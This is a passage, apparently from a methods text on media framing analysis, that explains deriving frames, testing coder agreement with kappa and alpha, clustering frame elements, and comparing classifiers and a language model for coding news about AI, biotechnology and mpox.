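To build such a table, an analyst reads a set of articles closely and notes the striking words, comparisons and images in each, along with any problem, cause, judgement or remedy the writer presents. The analyst groups devices that recur with the same reasoning into one package, then writes its organising idea as a full sentence to avoid catch-all labels such as "innovation". For the old-question lead, the sentence might be "The chatbot exposed a failing that was already there", and the main device is the age of the essay question. Reading more articles would show whether anyone else writes about ChatGPT this way.

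The frames an analyst finds depend on when the articles were published. According to Nisbet, officials and industry promoted nuclear energy almost exclusively as progress during its first two decades. Consumer advocates brought in public accountability in the mid-1970s. In 1979 the accident at the Three Mile Island power plant came within weeks of *The China Syndrome*, a film about a reactor and a secretive energy company, and accountability and runaway technology became the main ways of understanding the issue. An analyst deriving frames from the coverage of 1965 would have found little except progress. Frames derived from the first year of ChatGPT coverage could become outdated in the same way, so they need checking against later articles before analysts apply them to that coverage.

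### How a new technology strains a fixed list

Frost and Carter (2020), in *Reporting of screening and diagnostic AI*, applied an existing list, Nisbet's eight frames, to a new subject. They coded 136 articles, press releases and blog posts about AI that detects disease, published between April 2019 and March 2020. Each item could have more than one frame.

| Frame | Articles (of 136) |
|---|---|
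| Social progress | 131 |
| Economic development | 59 |
| Pandora's box | 6 |
| Scientific uncertainty | 5 |
| Public accountability | 5 |
| Morality and ethics | 4 |
| Middle way | 3 |
| Conflict and strategy | 1 |

Because one frame covered nearly all the articles and most of the others covered very few, Frost and Carter merged five of the small frames into a group of nine articles, which they called "alternative perspectives", and combined conflict and strategy with economic development. They say the five tended to occur together in a single argument for caution, and that a larger sample might have let them keep more of the original list. But the merged group mixes fear of uncontrollable technology with complaints about weak evidence and poor regulation, so we learn from it mainly that nine articles were less enthusiastic than the rest.

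The most common frames hide more differences between articles. Some of the 131 social progress articles presented AI as relief for overworked doctors, and some as part of a shift from treating disease to preventing it. An inductive reading could have made these separate frames. The lopsided result is still informative, because anyone who applies the eight frames to another technology can see whether its coverage was as one-sided.

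A fixed list also leaves out ideas that emerge after it is made. Nisbet concedes that advocates and experts began presenting climate change as a threat to public health, an interpretation that the general list did not cover. Generative AI is an even clearer case. Chatbots converse, and journalists who describe one as nearly a person are making a comparison that writers on nanotechnology had little reason to make.

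The old lists are still useful if Van Gorp is right that frames belong to a culture and change slowly, if at all, and that journalists apply familiar frames to each new subject. The evidence on runaway technology fits this view. The idea appeared in the nuclear debate of the 1970s and in a few of Frost and Carter's articles on medical AI four decades later. It was also one of three main narratives about risk that Sharon Friedman and Brenda Egolf found in American and British news on nanotechnology from 2000 to 2009, according to Chemistry World's *Newspaper articles are generally positive about nanotech, according to latest analysis*.

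People in these debates also reason from one technology to the next. *Frames and comparators*, a paper on how a debate about synthetic biology might develop, reports that politicians and scientists feared nanotechnology would meet the same suspicion as biotechnology, and tried to shift attention from risk to economic prospects. An analyst of AI news should therefore expect much of the coverage to fit frames from older technologies, and should look for new frames in the articles that don't fit.

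### Why open derivation makes studies hard to compare

Inductive studies of the same technology often produce different lists of frames. *From Hiroshima to Three-Mile-Island*, a study of 34 years of rhetoric against nuclear power in the United States, combines Gamson and Modigliani's methods with another scholar's and identifies four packages: Pandora's Box, Mirage, Devil's Bargain and Mirage Two. Pandora's Box looks much like runaway technology in the nuclear table above, but the two mirages have no obvious match there. The two lists come from different analysts and different material, since this study concentrates on opponents' rhetoric. Nobody can tell from the lists how much each difference contributed.

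Studies of nanotechnology news have the same problem. Friedman and Egolf's three risk narratives were runaway technology, science-based studies and regulation, and only regulation matches a name on Weaver, Lively and Bimber's list. Some of the mismatch arises because Friedman and Egolf looked only for articles that could alert readers to risks, which ruled out a progress frame.

For AI, Graves-Sandriman cites two lists of frames that share almost no words. Sun and colleagues (2020) found the frames superintelligence, AI superiority, AI revolution and strong AI in British and American news. Köstler and Ossewaarde (2022) found that German media presented AI as a key to the future, a solution to many problems, a benefit to industry and a black box with ethical difficulties. "AI revolution" and "key to the future" may be two names for one frame, but a reader can't tell without seeing the words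 and images each label covers.

That suggests an inductive study should publish the organising idea of each frame in a sentence, its typical devices, and a few passages that nearly qualified. Van Gorp adds that researchers should link a frame that fits only one issue to a more abstract "master" frame. The old-question frame concerns universities, but its more abstract idea, that a new tool exposes an old failing, could equally appear in a story about office work that a chatbot does in a minute. Another researcher can look for that idea in news about calculators or the internet. It also helps to code a sample of the articles with a fixed list of frames, so that the new frames have at least one point of comparison with earlier work.

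### Applying the four tests

Cappella and Jamieson's four tests (identifiable concepts and wording, common use, reliable coding, recognition by others) apply to frames from either route, but topics can pass most of them too. A study might use AI and healthcare, AI and jobs, and AI and education as its "frames". Journalists write such articles constantly, coders can separate health from education with few mistakes, and any reader would recognise the categories. These topics have trouble only with the first test, because articles on AI and healthcare share a vocabulary of hospitals and scans but not an idea of what is at issue. High agreement between coders is therefore weak evidence that a study has found frames, since coders agree most easily on what an article is about.

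Frost and Carter's results show that articles with the same healthcare label can frame AI very differently. In the typical social progress article, the problem is disease, the cause is slow and subjective manual testing, and the remedy is AI. In the nine cautious articles, AI creates problems of its own, which the writers attribute to developers' commercial values, their distance from medical research, or weak regulation. The remedy is stricter rules and algorithms that doctors can inspect. Five of these nine articles also use the progress frame.

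Graves-Sandriman names two AI studies that list topics while claiming to report frames: *How news media frame data risks in their coverage of big data and AI* (Nguyen, 2023) and *The news framing of artificial intelligence* (Nguyen and Hekman, 2024). The 2023 article lists politics, research, big technology companies and their products, and the "automated-datafied society" as its frames. At least the first three are certainly topics, because a newspaper can report on AI research, for example, as a triumph or as a scandal.

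Nguyen could reply that the article accurately calls these results "themes", so the complaint is about the word "frame" in its title. Nguyen also identified four kinds of risk in the coverage (cybercrime, misinformation, surveillance and bias), and a risk category at least defines a problem, which is one of Entman's four elements. Some theorists also use the word "frame" more loosely. Graves-Sandriman quotes Paul D'Angelo, who wrote that topic-specific frames are typically "facets of a topic" or themes drawn from its attributes, and accepts that a focus on regulation could count as a frame. By that standard, "politics" would seem to count too. But these replies defend the terminology more than the findings, because a reader still can't learn from "politics" whether journalists wanted governments to restrain AI companies or to help them.

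Other studies fail at an earlier stage. Graves-Sandriman criticises several, including Köstler and Ossewaarde's, for saying very little about how they identified their frames. Köstler and Ossewaarde's German list looks like a list of real frames, but another researcher would struggle to apply it.

### Graves-Sandriman's four categories

Graves-Sandriman proposes a compromise in which the categories are fixed and the frames within them are open. The model is called Frame Categories for Emerging Technologies, and it grew out of an earlier study of news about virtual and augmented reality. It has four categories, each with guiding questions for the analyst:

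- Conceptualization covers ideas peculiar to the technology.
- Newness covers how journalists present it as an advance.
- User Experience covers what it is like to use.
- Evaluation covers its benefits, risks and general worth.

Any two studies that use the model can be set side by side, category by category, even if they found different frames.

Graves-Sandriman tried the model on the 240 British articles about generative AI and the 248 about big data. The work had three stages:

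1. Read 20 randomly chosen articles from each set closely and note themes under the four categories. For generative AI this produced 55 themes, which Graves-Sandriman consolidated into 18 groups.
2. Turn the themes into lists of words, taken from the articles, the earlier virtual reality study and a thesaurus, and search all the articles for them. There were 235 words and phrases in 14 groups. Graves-Sandriman then checked every hit in context and removed those that a writer had negated or questioned, that referred to something else, that had another meaning, that belonged to a name, or that fell outside the article's text.
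3. Treat a theme as a frame if its words appeared in more than 10 per cent of the articles and the close reading had turned up framing devices for it.

The table gives the share of articles that contained at least one word from each list.

| Frame | Category | Generative AI | Big data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revolutionary | Newness | 63.8% | 32.1% |
| Mainstream | Evaluation | 33.3% | Not a frame |
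| Advanced | Newness | 30.8% | 19.5% |
| Important | Evaluation | 27.1% | 20.3% |
| Easy to Use | User Experience | 23.3% | 6.9%, so not a frame |
| Human-Like | Conceptualization | 14.6% | Not a frame |
| Vast | Conceptualization | Not a frame | 35.0% |

Another frame, Beneficial Yet Risky, appeared in both sets. Graves-Sandriman tracked it with separate lists of positive words, negative words, benefits and concerns. The generative AI articles contained more positive than negative words but mentioned concerns considerably more than benefits. The main concerns were misinformation and a threat to humanity's existence. This is close to a finding about tone, and Entman's complaint about adding up positive and negative messages applies to it.

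The headline "New AI can alter any photo with the click of a mouse" uses the Easy to Use frame. So does a report on the American screenwriters' strike, but it presents ease of use as a danger, raising concerns about scripts drafted "with a few simple prompts". The frame had always been favourable in the virtual reality study, and a word count alone would not have revealed the change.

### How far to trust the procedure

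Graves-Sandriman published the word lists, so other researchers can run them on other newspapers. Few inductive studies offer anything as easy to reuse. The check in context also keeps an article that says generative AI is "not revolutionary" from counting towards Revolutionary.

A sample of 20 articles is small but not unreasonable. If a frame appears in a fifth of the 240 articles, the chance that a random 20 include none of them is about 1 in 100. For a frame at the threshold of a tenth of the articles, the chance is about 1 in 9. These figures assume that the reader recognises the frame on sight. Graves-Sandriman did all the reading, grouping and checking alone, so nobody knows whether a second person would have come up with the same 18 groups.

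This matters most when testing whether coders can tell the frames apart. Graves-Sandriman holds that merging the overlapping themes satisfied this test. But the Advanced frame presents generative AI as a significant improvement on earlier technology, and the Revolutionary frame includes articles in which it replaces earlier technology by performing better. A headline in which Amazon's voice assistant gets "boosted" is given as an example of Revolutionary, but it could as easily illustrate Advanced. If some articles moved from one frame to the other, the 63.8 per cent figure could fall considerably.

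The 10 per cent threshold defines "commonly observed" numerically, and Graves-Sandriman says that other researchers may need a different one, depending on how frequent the themes in their samples are. A threshold of 15 per cent would exclude Human-Like, the only generative AI frame in the Conceptualization category, which is meant to capture what is distinctive about a technology. Two studies with different thresholds may therefore identify different frames even when their newspapers hardly differ.

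Longer word lists also make a theme look more common. Suppose that each word on a list appears in 1 per cent of articles, independently of the others. A list of 10 words would then match 9.6 per cent of articles, just under the threshold, and a list of 40 would match 33 per cent. In practice, words tend to cluster in the same articles, which weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. The effect could distort the comparison between the two technologies, because Graves-Sandriman used 37 terms only for the generative AI articles and 9 only for the big data articles. Searching both sets for the shared terms alone would show how much of the gap between 63.8 and 32.1 per cent remains.

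A word is also weak evidence of a frame. Checking the hits by hand raises precision, but it can't recover articles that express the idea in other words. The cheating lead describes a chatbot that "can write a passable essay in seconds", which conveys ease of use without the word "easy", and it would count only if the list included a phrase like "in seconds". An article that uses "breakthrough" once in its last paragraph also counts as much as one whose headline announces a new industrial revolution. Graves-Sandriman kept a count of every word, so a stricter version could require several hits, or one in the headline or lead. The current result shows that nearly two thirds of these articles used at least one word presenting generative AI as a transformation, but not that two thirds were built around the idea.

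Graves-Sandriman took the categories partly from theories of how innovations spread, which explain why people adopt new products, and nearly all the resulting frames describe the technology, such as how advanced, easy or human it is. The old-question lead is about the department and hardly describes ChatGPT, so a coder using the model would find little to record except perhaps that the tool is worth learning. The nuclear packages suit such stories better because they include the people in charge. Graves-Sandriman suggests that the model may need more categories. A good one to add would be responsibility, which covers who is to blame and who should act, according to the article.

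## Coding frames by hand and testing agreement

Researchers write down their rules for identifying frames and have at least two people apply them separately to the same articles. They then measure how far the coders agree beyond what chance would produce, to find out whether a second reader would see the same frames.

### The codebook and the unit

A codebook contains the written rules by which coders decide whether a frame or other feature is present. Each entry should have a question and rulings on the cases coders are likely to dispute. An (invented) entry for a study of AI news might look like this:

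> **Blames the technology.** Does the writer, or anyone the writer quotes or paraphrases, present an AI system or its maker as a cause of the problem? Answer yes even if someone else in the article disagrees. Answer yes if someone describes the system as making wrongdoing quick or easy. Answer no if the writer reports only that people used the system.

Coders would answer yes for the cheating lead, in which lecturers blame the chatbot, and no for the old-question lead, in which students merely "turned to ChatGPT". Without the rule on other people's views, one coder might count the lecturers' accusation while another ignored it because the reporter doesn't endorse it. An analyst who wants to separate journalists' frames from their sources' frames could ask the question twice, once about the journalist and once about the sources.

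The analyst also has to choose the unit that coders judge. Matthes and Kohring (2008), in *The Content Analysis of Media Frames*, report that most framing researchers code whole articles, possibly because an article is easy to define. The choice can greatly change the results. Suppose ten articles have ten paragraphs each, and every writer warns of runaway AI in just one paragraph. The frame appears in 100 per cent of units if coders judge articles, but in 10 per cent if they judge paragraphs.

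Coding by paragraph lets the coder record both frames when a reporter gives the lecturers one paragraph and the students the next. But few paragraphs, let alone headlines, contain all four frame elements. Matthes and Kohring think of frames as strategic views that actors put forward, so they expect to find several in one article. On that view, each speaker's statement might be a better unit than the article or the paragraph.

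### Training and double coding

Coders usually practise on articles from outside the study, compare their answers and help the analyst fix unclear rules. In *Content Analysis in Mass Communication* (2002), Lombard, Snyder-Duch and Bracken describe a pilot test during training, followed by a final test on a representative set of units. Lovejoy, Watson and colleagues worked this way when they studied 581 journal articles for *Assessing the Reporting of Reliability in Published Content Analyses* (2014). Their coders tried out the rules on batches of 20, 17 and 10 other articles. Each coder then took half of the 581, and both coded the same 86 so that the team could measure agreement.

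In the final test, coders must work alone. Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, a guide for users of a text-coding program, wants them to rely only on the written instructions. Coders who discuss hard cases, or settle them by consensus, will agree more often than a new team could with the same codebook. Using coders who are close friends or have a stake in the result causes the same problem. If a discussion during training produces a new ruling, the analyst should add it to the codebook and test it on fresh articles. Coders should discuss disagreements from the final test only after the analyst has calculated the agreement.

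Lovejoy and colleagues quote later advice from Lombard's team that the test should include at least 50 units or 10 per cent of the full sample, and rarely needs more than 300. The analyst should draw the units at random, but a random draw may miss a rare frame. If 3 per cent of articles present AI as a threat to human survival, there is about a one in five chance that a random 50 will include none of them. The coders could then agree on every article without having to recognise the frame. One remedy is to add articles that the first coder marked as containing it.

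### Cohen's kappa

Suppose two coders judge whether each of 100 articles contains a threat frame.

| | Coder B: yes | Coder B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: yes | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Coder A: no | 6 | 74 | 80 |
| Total | 18 | 82 | 100 |

They agree on 86 articles (12 + 74). But most articles don't contain the frame, and two people who nearly always answer no will often agree even if they haven't read anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

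kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

To estimate chance agreement, the analyst assumes that each coder answered at random but kept the same shares of yes and no. Coder A says yes to 20 per cent of the articles and coder B to 18 per cent, so by chance both would say yes to 0.20 × 0.18 = 0.036 of them and no to 0.80 × 0.82 = 0.656. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.692. Observed agreement is 0.86, so kappa is (0.86 − 0.692) / (1 − 0.692) = 0.168 / 0.308, or about 0.55. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

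Kappa is low here because both coders found the frame in only 12 of the 26 articles where at least one of them did. They would still report similar totals, 20 and 18 per cent. The overall percentage therefore varies less between coders than the list of articles behind it, and any comparison of outlets or months depends on that list.

Percentage agreement can be misleading. In an example from Lombard and colleagues, two coders both say yes to 81 articles out of 100, both say no to one, and disagree on the other 18, with each coder saying yes to nine of them. They agree on 82 per cent of the articles, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is exactly 0. Artstein and Poesio point out in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* that chance agreement also depends on the number of categories. Coders who choose at random, with equal probability, agree half the time with two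 categories and a third of the time with three.

Kappa has the opposite weakness, because it falls when a frame is rare. If the coders in the table had each found the frame in half of the articles and still agreed on 86, kappa would be (0.86 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.72. Lombard and colleagues report that such coefficients are generally considered too strict and plain percentages too lenient. Publishing the four counts alongside kappa lets readers judge the agreement for themselves.

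### Krippendorff's alpha

In its original form, kappa applies to two coders who sort items into categories without any order. Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of coders and for ordered scales, and it tolerates gaps where a coder skipped an item. The general formula, which Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, sets out step by step, is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement that chance would produce. For two coders and a yes-or-no question it becomes:

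alpha = 1 − (n − 1) × d / (n₀ × n₁)

Here n is the number of answers, d the number of articles on which the coders disagree, and n₀ and n₁ the numbers of no and yes answers. The coders gave 200 answers for the 100 articles, 162 no and 38 yes, and disagreed on 14 articles. Alpha is 1 − (199 × 14) / (162 × 38), or about 0.55, the same as kappa to two decimal places.

The choice of agreement measure matters more for ordered scales. In *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, Hayes and Krippendorff (2007) had five people rate how 40 newspaper articles portrayed a political challenger, on a four-step scale from sure loser to likely winner, though not everyone rated every article. Alpha was 0.76 when they accounted for the order of the steps and 0.48 when they ignored it, because most disagreements were a single step apart. A study that rates the tone of ChatGPT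 stories from very negative to very positive should use the ordered version for the same reason. Marzi, Balzano and Marchiori (2024) offer a free online calculator for alpha.

Hayes and Krippendorff also object to kappa on principle. Because kappa uses each coder's own habits as the baseline, it can rise when coders differ systematically. Suppose coder A had said yes to all 14 disputed articles and coder B to none. A would have found the frame in 26 articles and B in 12, which strongly suggests that they understood the rule differently. Observed agreement would still be 86 per cent and alpha 0.547, but kappa would rise from 0.545 to 0.559. The objection is sound, though the choice of coefficient hardly matters in a case like this.

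### What the thresholds are worth

Lombard and colleagues cite a review of rules of thumb, which concluded that everyone would accept a coefficient of 0.90, most people would accept 0.80 in most situations, and experts disagree about anything lower. Researchers often accept 0.70 in exploratory work, but a kappa of 0.55 is below all of these thresholds.

In *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, Reidsma and Carletta trace the 0.8 rule to Krippendorff's 1980 remark that correlations between hand-coded variables tend to be insignificant when reliability is below 0.8. He assumed that the coders' errors were random. To test how much this assumption matters, Reidsma and Carletta simulated coded data and trained a program to predict the labels. The program performed well despite random errors, even at low values of kappa. But when the simulated coder overused one label, the program learned the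 overuse along with the real pattern, and its test scores were misleadingly high. Where the real pattern was weak, this could happen even with a kappa above 0.8.

Human analysts can be misled in the same way. If the coder who said yes to 26 articles in 100 read all the tabloids, and the coder who said yes to 12 read all the broadsheets, alarm about AI would seem more than twice as common in the tabloids, even if the coverage was identical. Assigning articles to coders at random prevents this and comparing the coders' totals reveals it, but an agreement coefficient alone does neither.

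A small test also leaves a wide margin of error. In Hayes and Krippendorff's example, the 95 per cent confidence interval for alpha ran from 0.71 to 0.81. They estimated a 95 per cent probability that the true value was below 0.8, and about a 1 per cent probability that it was below 0.7. For the 100 articles about AI, a rough calculation gives an interval for kappa of 0.32 to 0.77.

An average agreement score can hide poor agreement on the frame itself. Lovejoy and colleagues warn that coders hardly ever disagree about variables such as a newspaper's name or a story's date, and that these raise the overall score. If nine easy variables score 0.95 and the frame scores 0.45, the average is 0.90. Lovejoy and colleagues examined 581 content analyses published in three leading communication journals between 1985 and 2010, and found that 24 per cent reported no reliability test. Of those that did,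 49 per cent used a coefficient that corrects for chance, and only 27 per cent gave a coefficient for every variable. Reporting improved over the period. Readers of an AI study need the coefficient for the particular frame in its main finding.

### Researcher frames

Even excellent agreement between coders doesn't show that journalists used the frames in the codebook. Coders trained on the same rules may consistently apply the same mistaken idea, and Artstein and Poesio compare them to two witnesses who share a prejudice. Matthes and Kohring therefore look at where the frames come from, and group earlier studies into five approaches that overlap in practice.

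| Approach | What the researcher does | Weakness, according to Matthes and Kohring |
|---|---|---|
| Hermeneutic | Interprets a small set of texts in depth, without counting | Readers can rarely tell how the researcher found the frames |
| Linguistic | Records the choice, place and structure of words and sentences, usually paragraph by paragraph | Too laborious for large samples, and unclear how the features add up to a frame |
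| Manual holistic | Finds frames by reading some articles, then has coders look for each frame as a whole | Everything depends on the first reading, which researchers often leave unexplained |
| Computer-assisted | Uses software to find words that occur together, or writes rules for combining them | Clusters of words may be topics, and software misses context |
| Deductive | Takes frames from earlier research and codes them with standard questions | Can't detect new frames |

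Matthes and Kohring's main complaint is that many researchers don't explain how they arrived at their frames. One wrote that a frame "emerged from the analysis", and another said the assessment rested on careful reading. They argue that without stated criteria, an analyst risks finding "researcher frames, not media frames". Coders can make this worse, because people who have learned a list of frames tend to fit every article to one of them. A coder who knows only a progress frame and a threat frame might file the old-question lead under threat because it's gloomy, and nobody would notice that the list was missing a frame.

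The deductive approach avoids the unexplained first reading, since anybody can inspect Semetko and Valkenburg's 20 yes-or-no questions. But the frames don't always fit new material. Matthes and Kohring mention a study in which Igartua and colleagues started from the same five frames and found that the answers fell into six groups.

Matthes later examined 131 framing studies published in fifteen communication journals between 1990 and 2005. *What's in a Frame?* (2009) lists four problems with them: imprecise measurement, a mostly descriptive focus, neglect of images, and too little reporting of reliability. These studies predate ChatGPT, but readers can easily check a new paper for the first and last problems by seeing whether it includes its coding questions and gives a reliability coefficient for each frame.

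### Coding frame elements and clustering the articles

Matthes and Kohring propose that coders answer simpler questions about Entman's four elements instead of judging whole frames. Software then groups articles with similar answers, and each group is a frame. Coders can't favour a particular frame because they don't know which frames the software will find.

A study of the university story might use eight yes-or-no variables, two for each element. The problem can be misconduct or outdated assignments, the cause can be the chatbot or the lecturers, the fault can lie with the students or the university, and the remedy can be a ban or a new kind of exam. The cheating lead and the old-question lead differ on all eight. A third article might match the cheating lead except that it recommends new exams instead of a ban. It would differ from the cheating lead on two variables and from the old-question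 lead on six.

The software starts with each article in its own cluster and merges two clusters at a time. Under the Ward method, which Matthes and Kohring used, it makes the merger that adds least to total heterogeneity, a measure of how far articles are from their cluster's average. Merging two single articles adds half the number of variables on which they differ. Merging the third article with the cheating lead adds 1 and merging it with the old-question lead adds 3, so it joins the cheating lead.

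Matthes and Kohring tried this on biotechnology coverage in the New York Times. They used 1,000 articles, 100 chosen at random from each year from 1992 to 2001, that two coders had already coded for an international project. The problem definition was an article's topic and its main actor. The causal element was who was responsible for benefits and risks, and the moral element was which benefits and risks the article mentioned. They split the decade at 1997, when the announcement of Dolly, the cloned sheep, set off a much wider debate.

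The software keeps merging clusters until only one remains, so researchers have to decide where to stop. They usually look for an "elbow", a point where the next merger adds much more heterogeneity than the last one did.

| Merger | Heterogeneity added, 1992–1996 | Heterogeneity added, 1997–2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Eight clusters to seven | Not reported | 38 |
| Seven to six | 56 | 40 |
| Six to five | 59 | 69 |
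| Five to four | 81 | 72 |
| Four to three | 105 | 95 |
| Three to two | 210 | Not reported |
| Two to one | 362 | Not reported |

In the first period, merging four clusters into three adds 105, and merging three into two adds 210. Because the increase doubles at that point, Matthes and Kohring stopped at three clusters. The last merger adds even more, but last mergers often do, so the largest single jump would have been a poor guide. The second period has no comparable break. The increase goes from 40 to 69 at the merger they rejected, then stays almost level at 72. They chose six clusters partly because the other solutions with three to seven clusters were no easier to interpret. That choice is reasonable, but it relies on the kind of researcher judgement the method was meant to reduce.

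| Frame | Share of articles, 1992–1996 | Share of articles, 1997–2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Economic Prospect | 38% | 11% |
| Genetic Identity | 31% | 24% |
| Research Benefit | 31% | 13% |
| Biomedical Prospects | Not found | 13% |
| Agri-Food: Pros & Cons | Not found | 13% |
| Biomedical Research | Not found | 25% |

The Economic Prospect frame presents biotechnology as good for the American economy and credits companies. Research Benefit covers scientists and their medical breakthroughs, and Genetic Identity covers the regulation of techniques such as genetic fingerprinting. After 1997 a critical frame appeared in news about genetically modified food. A deductive study that used the three frames of the early 1990s would have had no category for it, so being able to find new frames is an advantage.

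### How far to trust the clusters

The data came from an older project that had not coded treatment recommendations, so Matthes and Kohring used positive and negative judgements of biotechnology instead, assuming that criticism implies a call to stop it. This is a weak substitute, because a critic of genetically modified food may want labels on packets rather than a ban. An analyst who made the same assumption about AI news would treat a demand for audits as a demand to shut the systems down.

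The reliability check on the American coverage used only ten articles. Agreement between the two coders averaged 0.80 across all variables, but an average doesn't show how well they agreed on the difficult ones. In a separate check, coders from 12 countries coded just two articles. Their lowest agreement scores were 0.70 for positive judgement and 0.68 for negative judgement, the two variables that replaced the treatment recommendation.

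Matthes and Kohring also describe some clusters more neatly than their data support. They write that the Economic Prospect articles of the first period don't discuss risks at all, yet coders recorded companies as responsible for risks in 31 per cent of them and found a negative judgement in 37 per cent. They also describe the later Economic Prospect frame as precisely the same and count the recurrence of frames as evidence that the method works. But companies got credit for benefits in 75 per cent of the early articles and 25 per cent of the later ones, and mentions of health benefits fell from 40 to 2 per cent. The old cluster probably split in two, with much of its medical part becoming Biomedical Prospects.

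The clusters may depend heavily on topic. Of the 27 variables for the first period, 12 record the topic or the main actor, so articles on the same subject tend to cluster together whatever attitude their writers take. Biomedical Research, the largest cluster of the second period, has no causal attributions and hardly any moral evaluation, so it is hard to see why it should count as a frame under Entman's definition. An analyst of AI news could leave topics out of the clustering and then check whether each frame appears in stories about schools, offices and hospitals.

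Two design choices can also hide frames. Matthes and Kohring dropped every variable that applied to fewer than 5 per cent of articles, since rare variables hardly affect the clusters. Applied to the first months of ChatGPT coverage, that rule could have removed a cause or remedy that later became common. Their clustering also puts each article in exactly one group. Some of Frost and Carter's cautious articles also presented medical AI as progress, and this kind of clustering would have put each of them under only one of those frames.

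### Reliability and meaning

The approach rests on the claim that coders agree more about manifest content, which is visible on the surface, than about latent content, which a reader has to infer. Matthes and Kohring argue that a frame is exactly the sum of its parts, against the possible objection that it is more. If something else signifies a frame, they argue, researchers must make it explicit or give up measuring it.

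Interpretive scholars think this loses what they set out to study. Koenig (2004), in *Reframing Frame Analysis*, starts from Gitlin's view of frames as tacit theories, which writers rarely spell out in full. Suppose a shorter version of the old-question lead mentioned that the essay question was nine years old but left out the students' complaint about lecturers. Many readers would still fault the university. Coders following a manifest rule ("Does anyone in the article blame the university?") would all have to answer no, so they would agree perfectly while missing the point of the story.

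Koenig adds that formal procedures don't remove the researcher's influence. In one automated study, the words that identified an "environmental protection" frame included "any" and "major". Researchers also have to decide how many groups to extract. Matthes and Kohring likewise influenced their clusters by choosing the variables, stopping at six and supplying the names. Koenig still recommends working systematically, by reading a fair amount of material closely, choosing keywords that indicate each frame, and then searching the full collection for them.

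Koenig is right about what manifest rules miss, but studies still need to test agreement. Coders can agree about implied meanings too, if the rule is clear enough. Lombard and colleagues quote the argument that showing that coders share their judgements is more important when coding involves inference. A scholar who interprets thirty articles in depth can print the passages and let readers decide, but a study reporting that 35 per cent of articles blame universities covers hundreds of texts that readers won't see, so it needs evidence that another person would have counted roughly the same ones.

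An analyst can also write both rules. Coders first record whether anybody in the article blames the university. They then record whether the writer includes facts that would lead an ordinary reader to blame it, using a list of examples. Coders will probably agree less on the second question, and the study should report both coefficients. If 20 per cent of articles state the blame and another 15 per cent only imply it, counting only explicit statements would miss more than two fifths of the articles that blame the university.

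## Coding frames by computer

Völker and colleagues' coders took about three minutes per article to decide whether it was relevant. At that pace, one person would need about 450 hours to check the 8,924 AI articles in Piper and Pearman's corpus, before coding any frames. Researchers with that much text usually give at least part of the coding to a computer. They can choose from four kinds of method, each of which leaves some of the work to a human reader.

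| Method | What the analyst supplies | What comes out | What a person still has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | Words that indicate each frame | The articles that contain them | Check the hits in context and look for articles that use other words |
| Topic model | The articles, with no categories | Groups of words or articles | Interpret each group and decide whether it is a frame |
| Trained classifier | A few hundred hand-coded articles | A score for each frame in each new article | Code the training articles and a separate test set |
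| Prompted language model | A codebook and instructions | An answer for each article, with reasons on request | Write the codebook and code a test set |

Kunjar, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Computational frame analysis revisited*, illustrate the weakness of counting words with two sentences about AI in education that differ by a single word. In one the speakers are "supportive" of it, and in the other they are "not supportive". If "supportive" is on the list for a pro-AI frame, both sentences count as pro-AI. Putting "not" on a list of anti-AI words doesn't solve the problem, because "not" also occurs in a sentence such as "teachers welcome chatbots and are not afraid of them". Graves-Sandriman dealt with this by checking every hit in context, which is practical for 240 articles but hardly for 9,000.

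Some trained classifiers also ignore context. Naive Bayes, one of the simplest, calculates from hand-coded examples how strongly each word indicates a frame, but it treats every word as independent of the others. BERT and related models represent each word based on the words around it, so they represent "supportive" differently when it follows "not". These models come pretrained on large amounts of unlabelled text, so a few hundred hand-coded articles can be enough to adapt them to a new task.

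A classifier trained on coded texts reproduces the coders' decisions, including their simplifications. *Clash of the models* (2026) compares several BERT-type classifiers on Semetko and Valkenburg's five generic frames. Some paragraphs contained more than one frame, but the coders recorded only the dominant one. A classifier trained on such labels won't identify the second frame, however accurate it is.

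In zero-shot prompting, the analyst sends a language model the codebook with each article and no training examples. Few-shot prompting adds a handful of coded examples. Prompting saves the most labour at the start, but it makes it easy to skip hand coding altogether, and then nobody knows how often the model is wrong.

### The Mpox test

Kunjar and colleagues compared these methods with human coding on 3,314 American news articles about the 2022 epidemic of mpox, a viral disease then generally called monkeypox. The articles came from 131 outlets and appeared between May and October of that year. The researchers coded new material because a language model's training data may include the answers to a published test set.

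The researchers first filtered out articles that mentioned the disease only in passing. Two of them coded 500 articles for relevance and reached a kappa of 0.97 after a second round. Every program agreed well with their labels. DeBERTa, an improved version of BERT, scored 0.95, Naive Bayes 0.90, and Claude Sonnet 4, a large language model from Anthropic, 0.88. Word counts work well for this task because an article that uses "monkeypox" five times is very probably about monkeypox.

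Finding frames was much harder. The same two people coded 100 articles for seven frames, and one of them coded another 400 to train the classifiers. The table gives kappa for each frame. The programs' scores measure agreement with that researcher's final labels.

| Frame | Articles (of 100) | Coders before discussion | Coders after discussion | Naive Bayes | DeBERTa | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
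| Sexual stigma and transmission | 38 | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Preparedness and surveillance | 31 | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Broader health issues | 21 | 0.46 | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| Public health failure | 19 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Racial disparities and the virus's name | 12 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| Global relations | 10 | 0.39 | 0.71 | −0.02 | 0.24 | 0.51 |
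| Human interest | 9 | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| Average | | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.63 |

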